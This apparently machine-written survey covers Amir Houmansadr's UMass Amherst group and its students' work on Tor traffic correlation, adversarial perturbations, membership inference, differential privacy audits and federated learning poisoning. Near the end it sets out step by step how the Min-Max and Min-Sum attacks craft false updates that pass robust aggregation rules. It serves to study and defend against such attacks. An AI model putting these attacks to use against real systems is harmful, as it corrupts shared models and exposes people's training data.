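# Amir Houmansadr's students and their influence on AI privacy and security research

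## The research group, its graduates and its early attacks on network traffic

Amir Houmansadr is a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies the security and privacy of computer networks and artificial intelligence. His group first studied internet censorship and surveillance, particularly how governments recognise and block traffic they dislike and how users can get round that. Since about 2018 the group has also studied machine learning, particularly what a trained model reveals about its training data and how outsiders can corrupt a model during training. Much of that work came from five doctoral students, Alireza Bahramali, Milad Nasr, Virat Shejwalkar, Hamid Mozaffari and Ali Naseh. Some of them later took research posts at technology companies.

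Houmansadr completed a PhD at the University of Illinois in 2012 and spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. He joined the UMass Amherst faculty in fall 2014, received tenure in 2019 and became a full professor in 2025. His SPIN (Secure, Private Internet) Research Group looks for weaknesses in existing network protocols and services, then strengthens them or builds replacements. He also leads the UMass AI Security Lab with Eugene Bagdasarian, an assistant professor who works part-time at Google on the privacy and security of AI agents. The lab's research includes attacks on generative models, memorisation of training data and the security of autonomous agents.

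Judging by Nasr's publications, the group turned towards machine learning in 2018. In 2016 and 2017 Nasr and Houmansadr wrote about more efficient methods of traffic analysis and about decoy routing, a way round censorship in which cooperating routers secretly redirect a user's traffic. At the 2018 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security they had one paper on breaking the anonymity network Tor and another on training models that reveal less about their training data. Today six of the group's eleven PhD students list the security, privacy or trustworthiness of AI as their field, although both students who joined in 2026 work on network security.

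### The advising record

The group's list of graduates includes a year and one employer for each PhD but no hiring dates, so first jobs cannot be distinguished from current ones. The table combines this list with what is known of each student's thesis and career. Some of the matches are inferences, which are marked in the last column.

| Student | PhD | Thesis or field | Employer | Basis for the match |
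|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milad Nasr | 2022 | Privacy of machine learning; traffic analysis | DeepMind; since then reportedly OpenAI | Dates of study and earlier Google internships fit |
| Virat Shejwalkar | 2023 | *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* | Google | Thesis confirms year and adviser; employer by elimination |
| Hamid Mozaffari | 2023 | Security and fairness of federated learning | Oracle Labs | Internship at Oracle Labs in 2022 |
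| Alireza Bahramali | 2024 | Proposed in 2022 as *Towards Encrypted Network Traffic Analysis* | Microsoft | Year and employer by elimination; unconfirmed |
| Ali Naseh | Unconfirmed | Trustworthy generative AI | Unconfirmed | Fourth-year student in early 2025 |

The evidence that Houmansadr advised these students is stronger than the evidence about their employers. Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, names Houmansadr as dissertation director and committee chair, and Nasr's university homepage lists him as supervisor. Bahramali, Mozaffari and Naseh also name him as their supervisor.

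Naseh's status is the least certain. The group's list includes a 2026 PhD graduate with the word "LinkedIn" beside the entry, which may be an employer or a link to a profile. It also includes a current student who joined in 2021 and works on AI security and privacy, which fits someone who was in the fourth year in early 2025. The graduate who finished in 2021 and went to Snap is not one of the five, since all five were still studying after that year.

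Several of the students worked for companies well before they graduated. Nasr held a Google PhD fellowship from 2019 and interned at Google Brain in 2020 and at Facebook and Google Research in 2021. Mozaffari went to Oracle Labs in 2022 and Naseh to Oracle in 2024. Company researchers may therefore have contributed a good deal to papers the students wrote at Amherst, which makes it harder to say how much credit belongs to the group.

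### Gradients, membership inference, federated learning and differential privacy

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the formula fits the data. The gradient is a vector that shows how the model's error on given data changes with each parameter. It points towards greater error, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and predicts *w* times the input. If *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9, the model predicts 6 and its squared error is 9. The derivative of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18, so the error falls as *w* rises. Raising *w* slightly, to 2.18, cuts the squared error to about 6. Large models repeat this with billions of parameters. Because the gradient is calculated from the data, it also carries information about the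 data.

Membership inference is an attack that infers whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trains a model only on patients who have a certain disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training set has learned the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs a name. One simple version of the attack, which eCampusOntario's open textbook lists among the standard techniques, uses the model's confidence. If the model assigns 97% confidence to its prediction for the neighbour's record and only about 70% for similar records, the attacker guesses that the neighbour's record was in the training data. The dissertation *Inference Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* treats such attacks as a lower bound on what a model leaks, because a better attacker might learn more. An attacker who can read the model's parameters has more information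 than one who sees only its outputs, and an attack with access to the parameters is called a white-box attack.

Federated learning trains one shared model from updates that many clients compute on their own data, without sharing that data. In a keyboard app, each phone might use its owner's typing to calculate a change to the model and send only that change to a server. If three phones send changes of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 for a parameter, a server that averages them adds 0.2 to it. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri both use the technique, according to Shejwalkar. Keeping the raw data on the phone does not by itself make it private. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that recover clients' training data from the updates, as well as attacks in which clients deliberately send bad updates.

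Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number epsilon (ε), on how much one record can change what a training algorithm outputs. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm *A* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure, often zero in simple cases. A survey on drug use gives an example. Each person secretly answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then at most three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. No single answer settles anything about the person who gave it, yet the researcher can still estimate the overall rate, because the share of false answers is known. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At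 ε = 8 the permitted ratio is almost 3,000, and the guarantee alone then excludes very little.

### DeepCorr and the matching of Tor connections

Bahramali's work is mostly in the group's older area, network research, and began with Tor. Tor is the most widely used anonymity system, with more than two million daily users in 2018. It sends traffic through a chain of relays under layers of encryption, so no single relay can identify both the sender and the recipient.

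Encryption hides what packets contain but not when they travel or how large they are. Tor has to be fast enough for web browsing, so its public relays do not disguise those features. An observer who sees traffic entering and leaving Tor can try to use them to match the two, a technique called flow correlation. The observer might run some of the relays or tap the networks that the traffic crosses. Earlier research had estimated that a single malicious network operator could attack roughly 40% of Tor circuits in this way.

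Until 2018 most specialists thought the method too unreliable to use on a large scale. Congestion in Tor delays packets irregularly, and the network splits and repacks many of them. Existing systems compared the two streams with general-purpose statistics, such as rank correlation, that work poorly with such noise. RAPTOR, the strongest of these systems, needed about 100 megabytes of traffic from each connection, collected over five minutes, which is far longer than most visits to a website. Its designers had tested it on only 50 target connections.

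*DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) replaced the fixed statistic with one that a neural network learns. The network receives the packet timings and sizes of two flows, one from each side of Tor, and scores whether they belong to the same connection. The researchers generated about 25,000 Tor flows for training, so they knew which pairs matched. Because the network learned how Tor typically distorts traffic rather than what particular websites look like, it could match flows even when their destinations and circuits were absent from the training data. Training took about a day on one graphics card, and an attacker would have to repeat it about once a month.

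DeepCorr matched connections with 96% accuracy using 900 packets per flow, or roughly 900 kilobytes, compared with 4% for RAPTOR on the same traffic. The experiments used visits to popular websites over the live Tor network, not a simulation. The test was favourable, however, because the researchers paired each flow with exactly one other to compare fairly with RAPTOR. A real observer does not know whether a flow's partner is in the collection at all.

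Their stricter test allowed any number of matches. With 300 packets per flow, DeepCorr found 80% of the true pairs while accepting one false pair in a thousand; earlier methods found under 5% at the same error rate. Even that error rate can produce many wrong matches, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of connections. Among 1,000 connections there are a million possible pairs, so an attacker would collect about 800 correct matches and about 1,000 wrong ones. Among 10,000 connections, wrong matches would outnumber correct ones by more than twelve to one. Longer recordings improve the attacker's odds, as does any outside information that narrows the list of suspects.

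Se Eun Oh and colleagues addressed this weakness in *DeepCoFFEA* (2022). They trained a pair of networks to turn each flow into a short list of numbers, so that matching flows lie close together and are quick to compare. They also cut the flows into short windows and combined the results by majority vote, because a false pair seldom matches in most windows. With settings chosen to keep false matches rare, their system found 93% of true pairs, while earlier attacks found at most 13%, and it ran about a hundred times faster. DeepCorr's reported figures therefore overstate how well it could work against a large number of users, but DeepCoFFEA kept its central idea, a learned measure of similarity. Mathews, a member of the *DeepCoFFEA* team, later wrote a doctoral thesis on the same subject at the Rochester Institute of Technology, *Advancing Applications of Deep Learning on Network Traffic Analysis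 and Fingerprinting* (2025).

Tor add-ons called pluggable transports disguise traffic between a censored user and an entry point. Nasr and colleagues tested DeepCorr against the transports in use in 2018 and found that meek and the basic mode of obfs4 gave little protection. A mode of obfs4 that also alters packet timing did better, but few entry points ran it and no public relay did. Oh and colleagues likewise found the existing lightweight defences insufficient. Stronger disguises use more bandwidth and slow traffic further, and Tor is already slow and short of bandwidth.

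Bahramali also led a study of encrypted messaging apps, *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (2020), with Houmansadr and three other researchers. They found that someone who only watches encrypted traffic from Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp can often identify the administrators and members of a particular channel. They also released IMProxy, a countermeasure that users can run without help from the app's maker.

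### Turning the method round

A small, carefully chosen change to an input, known as an adversarial perturbation, can make a neural network misclassify something it would otherwise get right. To find one, an attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the input in the direction that increases the error. For DeepCorr and similar systems, the "attacker" is the user under surveillance, who gains protection if slightly altered traffic can confuse the observer's network.

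This is much harder with network traffic than with photographs, the usual subject of such experiments. A photograph is available in full before it is altered, but a Tor client has to send each packet before the later ones are available. Storing the whole connection first would make browsing too slow to use, so the alteration must work on traffic that does not exist yet. It must also keep the connection valid. Software can delay a packet but cannot send it before it arrives, and it can add padding but cannot drop bytes that the recipient needs. Delaying one packet may also delay those behind it, so the timings cannot change independently.

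In *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr dealt with both difficulties. They trained a perturbation on many connections so that it would probably work on an unseen one, which is why they called it "blind". Remapping functions then turn each proposed change into one that the network protocol allows. The team built the result into a working pluggable transport for Tor and used it against flow correlation and against website fingerprinting, in which an observer recognises the site a person is visiting from the pattern of its traffic. A perturbation made for one neural network often worked against another of a different design, which matters because users cannot know which model an observer runs. Existing countermeasures did poorly against the perturbations, but the researchers also designed a tailored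 one that an observer could use, so the protection is not necessarily permanent.

Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) then applied the same approach to radio in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*. Engineers had started to use neural networks in receivers to decode messages or recognise the type of incoming signal. The paper studied a jammer that broadcasts a faint extra signal to make such a receiver fail. Like the Tor client, the jammer has to send its signal before it can know what the legitimate transmitter will send. It also has limited power, can only add its signal to the legitimate one, and cannot control exactly how the two waves line up on arrival.

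Earlier attacks had met the first requirement with one universal perturbation, a fixed signal that spoils almost any transmission. A receiver can defeat it fairly easily because radio systems regularly send pilot signals, whose content the receiver has in advance. The receiver subtracts the pilot from what arrived, which leaves the noise and the jammer's signal. Because the jammer's signal never changes, the receiver can estimate it and subtract it from everything that follows.

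Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator, a network *G* that turns a random number *z* into a fresh perturbation each time. Writing *y* for a received signal, *f* for the target network and *l* for its error, they looked for the generator that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average over *z* of Σ *l*( *f*(*y* + *G*(*z*)), *f*(*y*) )

The sum runs over a set of example signals. The generator's goal is to change the receiver's answers as much as possible, on average, across random numbers and transmitted signals. During training, the researchers rotated the phase of the perturbation at random to simulate a jammer that cannot control alignment. They added a term that pushes the perturbations far apart, so that learning one helps a receiver little against the next. They also trained a second neural network to distinguish the perturbations from natural noise, and penalized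 the generator whenever that network succeeded.

That last addition made the jamming much harder to detect and weakened the attack only slightly. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many perturbations it catches with how often its alarms are right, fell from 0.99 to 0.6, where 0.5 amounts to guessing.

The team tested three kinds of receiver. One was part of an autoencoder system, in which neural networks act as both transmitter and receiver. Even when this system was trained on perturbed signals as a defence, the attack raised the share of wrongly decoded messages by four orders of magnitude. The perturbation was 6 decibels weaker than the signal, or about a quarter of the signal's power. At similar power, the older single-perturbation attack did almost nothing to the same defended system. In OFDM, a scheme that spreads data over many parallel frequencies, the new attack multiplied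 bit errors by nine, while the old one had a negligible effect.

The clearest comparison comes from modulation recognition, in which a neural network identifies the method a radio wave uses to carry data. The test used a public collection of 220,000 signal samples covering 11 such methods. When the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation, the new attack reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23, while the old one reduced it only to 0.67. Even 0.23 is above the roughly 0.09 expected from guessing among 11 equally common methods.

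These numbers support a narrower claim than the Tor results do. The researchers modelled the channel's natural noise as Gaussian, the standard assumption, and trained the perturbations to resemble it. Interference in a real city is messier, which could help hide the jammer's signal or could disrupt it. The paper does show that a defence that works against one fixed perturbation may fail completely when the attacker can choose from a very large number of them. Earlier defences looked sound partly because nobody had tested them against an adaptive attacker, a problem the group's students encountered again when they examined defences for federated learning.

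Bahramali's own research stayed closer to networks. DeepCorr needs thousands of labelled flows and monthly retraining, which is a general drawback of the approach. *Design and Implementation of Algorithms for Traffic Classification* (2021), another Amherst dissertation, draws the same contrast between deep networks, which cope well with complicated noise, and simpler statistical methods, which don't need large training sets. Bahramali later worked on traffic analysis that learns from little labelled data. Internships in 2021 and 2022 involved product recommendations at the online marketplace Faire and the matching of medical vocabularies at the health data company Truveta, and were unrelated to attacks or privacy. Of the five students, Bahramali has the weakest direct connection to AI privacy. Nasr, who worked on both the Tor and the radio attacks, was already using gradients by then to find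 out what a model had learned about individual people.

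## Milad Nasr: from membership inference to privacy audits

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference to machine learning in 2017, with attacks that used only a model's outputs. The attacks worked best on overfitted models, which perform much better on their training data than on new data. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr asked how much more an attacker could learn from a model's parameters. They presented their white-box attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

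### Recognising training records by their gradients

The attack works because the gradients for the training records shrink towards zero as the model's error on those records falls. The earlier one-parameter model predicts *w* times the input. If it trains only on a record with input 3 and correct answer 9, *w* settles at 3 and the gradient for that record is zero. A record outside the training data, with input 3 and correct answer 8, has a gradient of 2 × 3 × (9 − 8) = 6. A large network often has far more parameters than training records, so this difference can persist even when the network predicts new data well.

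To test a record, the attacker runs it through the model and calculates the error and its gradient with respect to each layer's parameters. A second neural network takes these as input, together with the layers' outputs and the correct label. It processes each layer's data separately, then combines the results into a probability that the record was in the training data.

The second network has to learn from records whose membership the attacker already knows. In the main experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, the attacker had 25,000 of the model's 50,000 training images and 5,000 images from outside the training set. Few real attackers would have that much data. The researchers also built a version that needs no labelled examples and sorts records into two clusters. Its attack accuracy on their main target was 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for the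 version trained on labelled examples.

That target was DenseNet, a publicly available image classifier with 82% accuracy on new images. An attacker who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The paper contains two accuracy figures for the black-box attack on this model, 54.5% in the introduction and 67.7% in the table of results, so access to the parameters added either 20 percentage points or fewer than seven. The smaller gain fits better with the other four models, where the gain ranged from about one point to six. Adding the outputs of the inner layers, without gradients, gave almost no improvement on any model.

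Federated learning gives an attacker more information, because clients and the server exchange the model's parameters repeatedly during training. When four clients trained a DenseNet, one that only observed the shared model identified the others' training records with 72.2% accuracy. A server that only observed training reached 79.2%, because it receives each client's update separately.

Attackers can also interfere with training by changing the shared model to increase its error on a record of interest. If a client holds that record, its training quickly lowers the error again; otherwise, the error stays high. A server can also isolate a client by withholding everyone else's updates, so that the client's copy of the model fits its own data more closely. A server that did both reached 87.3% accuracy. However, these experiments were very small compared with training a phone keyboard model.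 On another model, AlexNet, the attack accuracy of a client that only observed fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

### A defence trained against an attacker

The same three researchers had already proposed a defence in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018). It turns training into a contest between the model *f* and an attacker *h*, which is another neural network:

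choose *f* to minimise: error(*f*) + λ × (the largest gain any *h* can achieve against *f*)

The gain measures how well *h* separates training records from other records using the model's outputs, and λ sets how much privacy counts relative to accuracy. Training alternates between improving the attacker against the current model and updating the model to fit its data and lower the attacker's gain. If this works, the model's outputs on training records look like its outputs on other records. The researchers reported that their attacker ended up performing close to random guessing, while the model lost a little accuracy.

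A model trained this way learns to resist one kind of attacker, but others may still succeed. Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal of Princeton tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), using simpler attacks that compare a model's confidence with a separate threshold for each class. They found that the defended models leaked more than the original evaluation had suggested, and that stopping ordinary training early gave comparable protection. Song and Mittal later worked on a different defence with the Amherst group, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in a paper that Nasr lists under 2022.

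### Why average accuracy misleads

All of this early work relied heavily on average accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that this is the wrong measure for privacy. Nasr was one of the six authors, who are listed alphabetically. He was affiliated with both Google and Amherst, and the other five were at Google.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but A reveals with certainty whether some people's data was used in training, while B is practically useless.

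The same thing happened with a real attack, which assumes that records with a low error were in the training data. Its accuracy on an image classifier was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising images that had *not* been in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly identifies) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack with 60% accuracy identified no members. The main DenseNet figures from 2019 are also average accuracies, so they do not measure how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

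Their own attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being harder to learn than others. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the target record and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's errors on that record. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the attacked model's error on the record. LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier methods at low false-positive rates. By 2025 researchers usually assessed attacks by their performance at low false-positive rates, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). Training enough shadow models for LiRA is often impractical for large language models.

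### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

The two error rates also connect an attack to differential privacy. Let *D* be a dataset that contains a certain record and *D′* the same dataset without it. Let *S* be the set of trained models for which the attacker answers "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that training on *D* produces a model in *S*, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for *D′*. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

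TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attacker detects the record in 20% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm for 1% of those trained without it. Ignoring δ, ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01) = ln(20), or about 3.0. A typical δ of 0.00001 hardly changes this bound. If those rates are exact, a claim that the training method satisfies ε = 1 is false.

Sampling error matters much more. If the rates come from 1,000 models of each kind, the attacker has seen only ten false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be 1.8%. Using the pessimistic end of each rate's 95% confidence interval lowers the bound to about 2.3.

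This calculation is the core of a privacy audit. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the proof or the code is wrong. If it is far below, the proof may be too cautious or the attack too weak, and the audit alone is not enough to tell which.

### Auditing with thousands of runs, then two, then one

Nasr's audits concern DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD caps the length of each record's gradient, so that no record can move the model far, and adds random noise to the total. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea had audited it in 2020 with specially crafted records. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to six attackers of increasing power. Houmansadr is not an author. Nasr's four co-authors all worked at Google Brain, where Nasr had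 interned in summer 2020.

In each trial, one algorithm chooses two datasets that differ in a single record. The researchers pick one at random and train a model on it, and a second algorithm guesses which one they used. They ran most experiments about 1,000 times. The weakest attacker could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a claimed ε of 4, this attacker had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates alone would imply an ε of 2.1, but with so few detections the statistically safe bound was 0.31.

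Crafting the record helped the attacker, but seeing every intermediate model helped surprisingly little. The strongest attacker could also insert gradients and choose the entire dataset, so that the other records did nothing to hide the signal. With the learning rate also set to zero, the measured ε was 3.6, compared with the claimed 4. These settings would not produce a useful model, but the privacy guarantee has to cover them. Nasr and colleagues concluded that theorists could not prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD without restricting what the attacker can do. A client in federated learning could realistically have some of these powers, such as inserting gradients.

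The amount of computation required was a serious drawback. The experiments with the weakest attacker took 3,000 GPU hours, and even 1,000 correct guesses with no errors could not have shown an ε above 5.60.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit to two. Nasr was at Google by then. The auditor sees every update and inserts a canary gradient, which is zero everywhere except in one position. At each step, the trainer calculates one noisy update with the canary and one without, and the auditor measures how strongly each points in the canary's direction. Training therefore provides thousands of trials, one per step.

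The audit also needs fewer observations, because the auditor knows that the noise follows a bell curve and can use common outcomes to estimate how often rare ones occur. In one simple test, 1,000 observations were enough where the older calculation needed 100 million. On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, the audit measured an ε of 7.09 with a Bayesian estimate and 5.80 with a more conservative confidence interval.

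An audit this precise can find programming errors. When the researchers deliberately shortened gradients after averaging them instead of before, the measured ε was above 35, though the code was supposed to guarantee 1.27. They also detected noise that was slightly too weak, with a true ε of 1.57, which older audits missed. The method measures single steps and relies on theory to add them up, so it would probably miss a mistake in how the code selects records for each step. It also depends on access to the updates. When the attacker saw only the final model, the researchers had to train 2,000 models, and the measured ε fell to about 1.6, against a theoretical ε of 8.

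Even two runs are too many for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, all at Google, put many canaries into the same run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then guesses the results of the coin flips, with the option of skipping uncertain cases. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the expected share of correct guesses to

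e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. A share of 80% corresponds to ε = ln(4), or about 1.4, and allowing for luck lowers the bound to around 1.2. Other researchers had already tested many records at once, but they had to assume that the guesses were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the shortcut is valid without that assumption.

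They tried it with 5,000 canaries among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, but the audit was much less precise, measuring an ε of 3.5 when the claimed value was 8. The table compares the audits at a claimed ε of 4.

| Audit | Attacker's powers | Training runs or trials | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, weakest attacker | Queries the finished model | About 1,000 | 0.31 |
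| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, strongest attacker | Chooses the dataset, inserts gradients, sees every update | About 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Inserts gradients, sees every update | 2 | 3.40 or 3.73 |
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | Inserts gradients for 5,000 canaries, sees every update | 1 | 1.8 |

Audits remain weakest when the auditor sees only the finished model, as outside auditors usually do. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) improved these audits by choosing the worst possible starting parameters, and measured an ε of 4.96 on CIFAR-10 for a claimed ε of 10. An auditor still needs the developer's cooperation to choose those parameters. *UniAud* (2025) reports that black-box audits using a single run are considerably looser than white-box ones.

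### Auditing a model that already exists

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, none of whom belongs to the Amherst group, built on the one-run proof in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026). Their method removes the auditor's need to take part in training. The auditor needs the finished model, or query access to it, and two sets of records, one known to have been in the training data and one known not to have been.

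Without coin flips, the two collections may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, anyone can tell them apart by vocabulary. A naive audit would report a leak even if the model had learned nothing. Cebere and colleagues estimate how likely each record is to be a member from its content alone. One of their corrections separates the effect of these existing differences from the total apparent leak, and another adjusts the guess for each record.

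They obtained lower bounds above zero for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for GPT-2-small, a small language model. The method also works on models with no claimed ε, though there is then no upper limit to check the result against. It loses power when the two collections barely overlap, and it depends on good estimates of how they differ. Outsiders know only part of a large commercial model's training data, so those estimates may be the hardest part of auditing one.

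Detecting that a record was used in training is also different from recovering it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four language models. Strong membership scores did not reliably indicate which of these records an attacker could extract.

### Use in tools, standards and companies

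Shokri, who helped develop the 2019 attack, brought it into practical software with Sasi Kumar Murakonda. Their tool, described in *ML Privacy Meter* (2020), measures a model's leakage with black-box and white-box membership inference. They intended it for organisations that have to comply with data protection law, and cited guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the privacy risks of models. That guidance supports measuring such risks in general, but does not amount to NIST adopting this attack or the later audits.

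Google's open-source TensorFlow Privacy library is another route. Google's team added Song and Mittal's methods to it, and Carlini and colleagues later published the code for LiRA in its repository. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues wrote that libraries of membership inference attacks, including ML Privacy Meter, were the basis of most privacy analysis of models in production. Most of them were Google researchers and well placed to know, but they did not name any products.

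Evidence that companies routinely run the later audits is thinner. Nasr gave talks on the 2021 audit at Oracle and Facebook that summer. The 2023 team encouraged developers to add the two-run audit to their testing and noted that it could work with the TensorFlow Privacy, Opacus and JAX Privacy libraries. Neither the talks nor the encouragement shows that anyone adopted the audits. Use in research is much easier to establish. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a study of how to design better canaries, combines the one-run procedure with the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, and cites the 2023 two-run audit for a tighter way to estimate ε.

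Houmansadr contributed directly to this work mostly at its beginning, when he co-wrote the 2018 defence and the 2019 attack. The index ML Anthology lists further audits that Nasr co-wrote in 2024 and 2025, including one of large language models, none of them with Houmansadr. Nasr learned to attack models at Amherst but developed the audits largely with colleagues at Google.

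## Virat Shejwalkar and Hamid Mozaffari: poisoning in federated learning

Nasr measured what one participant in federated learning could learn about the others' data. Virat Shejwalkar and Hamid Mozaffari studied how participants could deliberately damage the shared model through poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or the updates that clients send to the server. Both concentrated on untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs, rather than on backdoors, which make a model fail only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose.

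The damage an attacker can do depends on the aggregation rule, the server's method of combining client updates. Plain averaging gives no protection. If two phones send changes of +0.2 and +0.3 to a parameter and a third sends −1,000, the average is about −333. Researchers had therefore designed rules that limit the influence of extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and picks the one closest to its neighbours, while Multi-Krum picks several and averages them.

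### Hiding a false update among honest ones

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), looked for the most harmful update that such rules would still accept. The attacker first estimates the average of the honest updates, for example by training on clean data from the devices it controls. It then adds a step in a harmful direction:

false update = honest average + γ × harmful direction

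The simplest harmful direction is the reverse of the honest average. Another makes the largest changes to the parameters on which honest clients disagree most. The number γ sets how far the attacker moves in the chosen direction. The attacker tries a large γ on its own copy of the aggregation rule, then adjusts it by smaller and smaller amounts to find the largest value the rule accepts.

That search requires knowledge of the rule, which a company can keep secret. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks that do without it. In the Min-Max attack, the false update *m* may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

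max over *i* of ‖*m* − *u*ᵢ‖ ≤ max over *i*, *j* of ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ‖

Suppose three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3 for a single parameter. Their average is 2, and the two most distant updates are 2 apart. The harmful direction is downwards, so the false update is 2 − γ. Its distance from the farthest honest update, 3, is 1 + γ. That distance can't exceed 2, so γ can be at most 1 and the false update can go as low as 1, which is identical to one of the honest updates.

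An attacker can do more damage than a shift from 2 to 1 when honest clients' updates differ by much more than the size of their average, as they often do. If three honest clients send −3, 1 and 5, their average is 1, and the same condition allows a false update of −3. The average of all four updates is then zero, so a single attacker has stopped progress on that parameter.

The Min-Sum attack keeps the sum of squared distances from the false update to all the honest ones no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update. For the updates 1, 2 and 3, the false update can again go no lower than 1. In real networks, which have millions of parameters, Min-Sum generally stays closer to the honest average than Min-Max does, so it is better at getting past strict rules such as Krum.

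The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with 10 malicious clients out of 50. The attackers knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule. "A Little Is Enough" is an earlier attack that adds a small amount of noise to the average. Bulyan is an aggregation rule that combines Multi-Krum with a trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss, A Little Is Enough | Loss, Min-Max | Loss, Min-Sum |
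|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The damage varied greatly with the task. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the two attacks reduced accuracy under the median rule by at most 3.4 percentage points. On FEMNIST, which contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, Min-Max reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum from 86.6% to 7.1%.

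The number of clients in each round also mattered. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the accuracy loss from the Min-Max attack under the trimmed mean fell from 38.7 points to 6.5, because some rounds included few or no malicious clients. Shejwalkar returned to this effect a year later.

### Filtering the updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, Divide-and-Conquer. It assumes that false updates do serious damage only if they pull the average far from that of the honest updates, and that this pull can be detected. The server takes a random sample of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, because the calculation would be too demanding for all of them. It subtracts the average update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It then scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction, discards those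 with the highest scores and averages the rest.

A theorem shows when this works. Let α be the malicious share of the updates, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much the updates in each group vary in any direction. The method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / α

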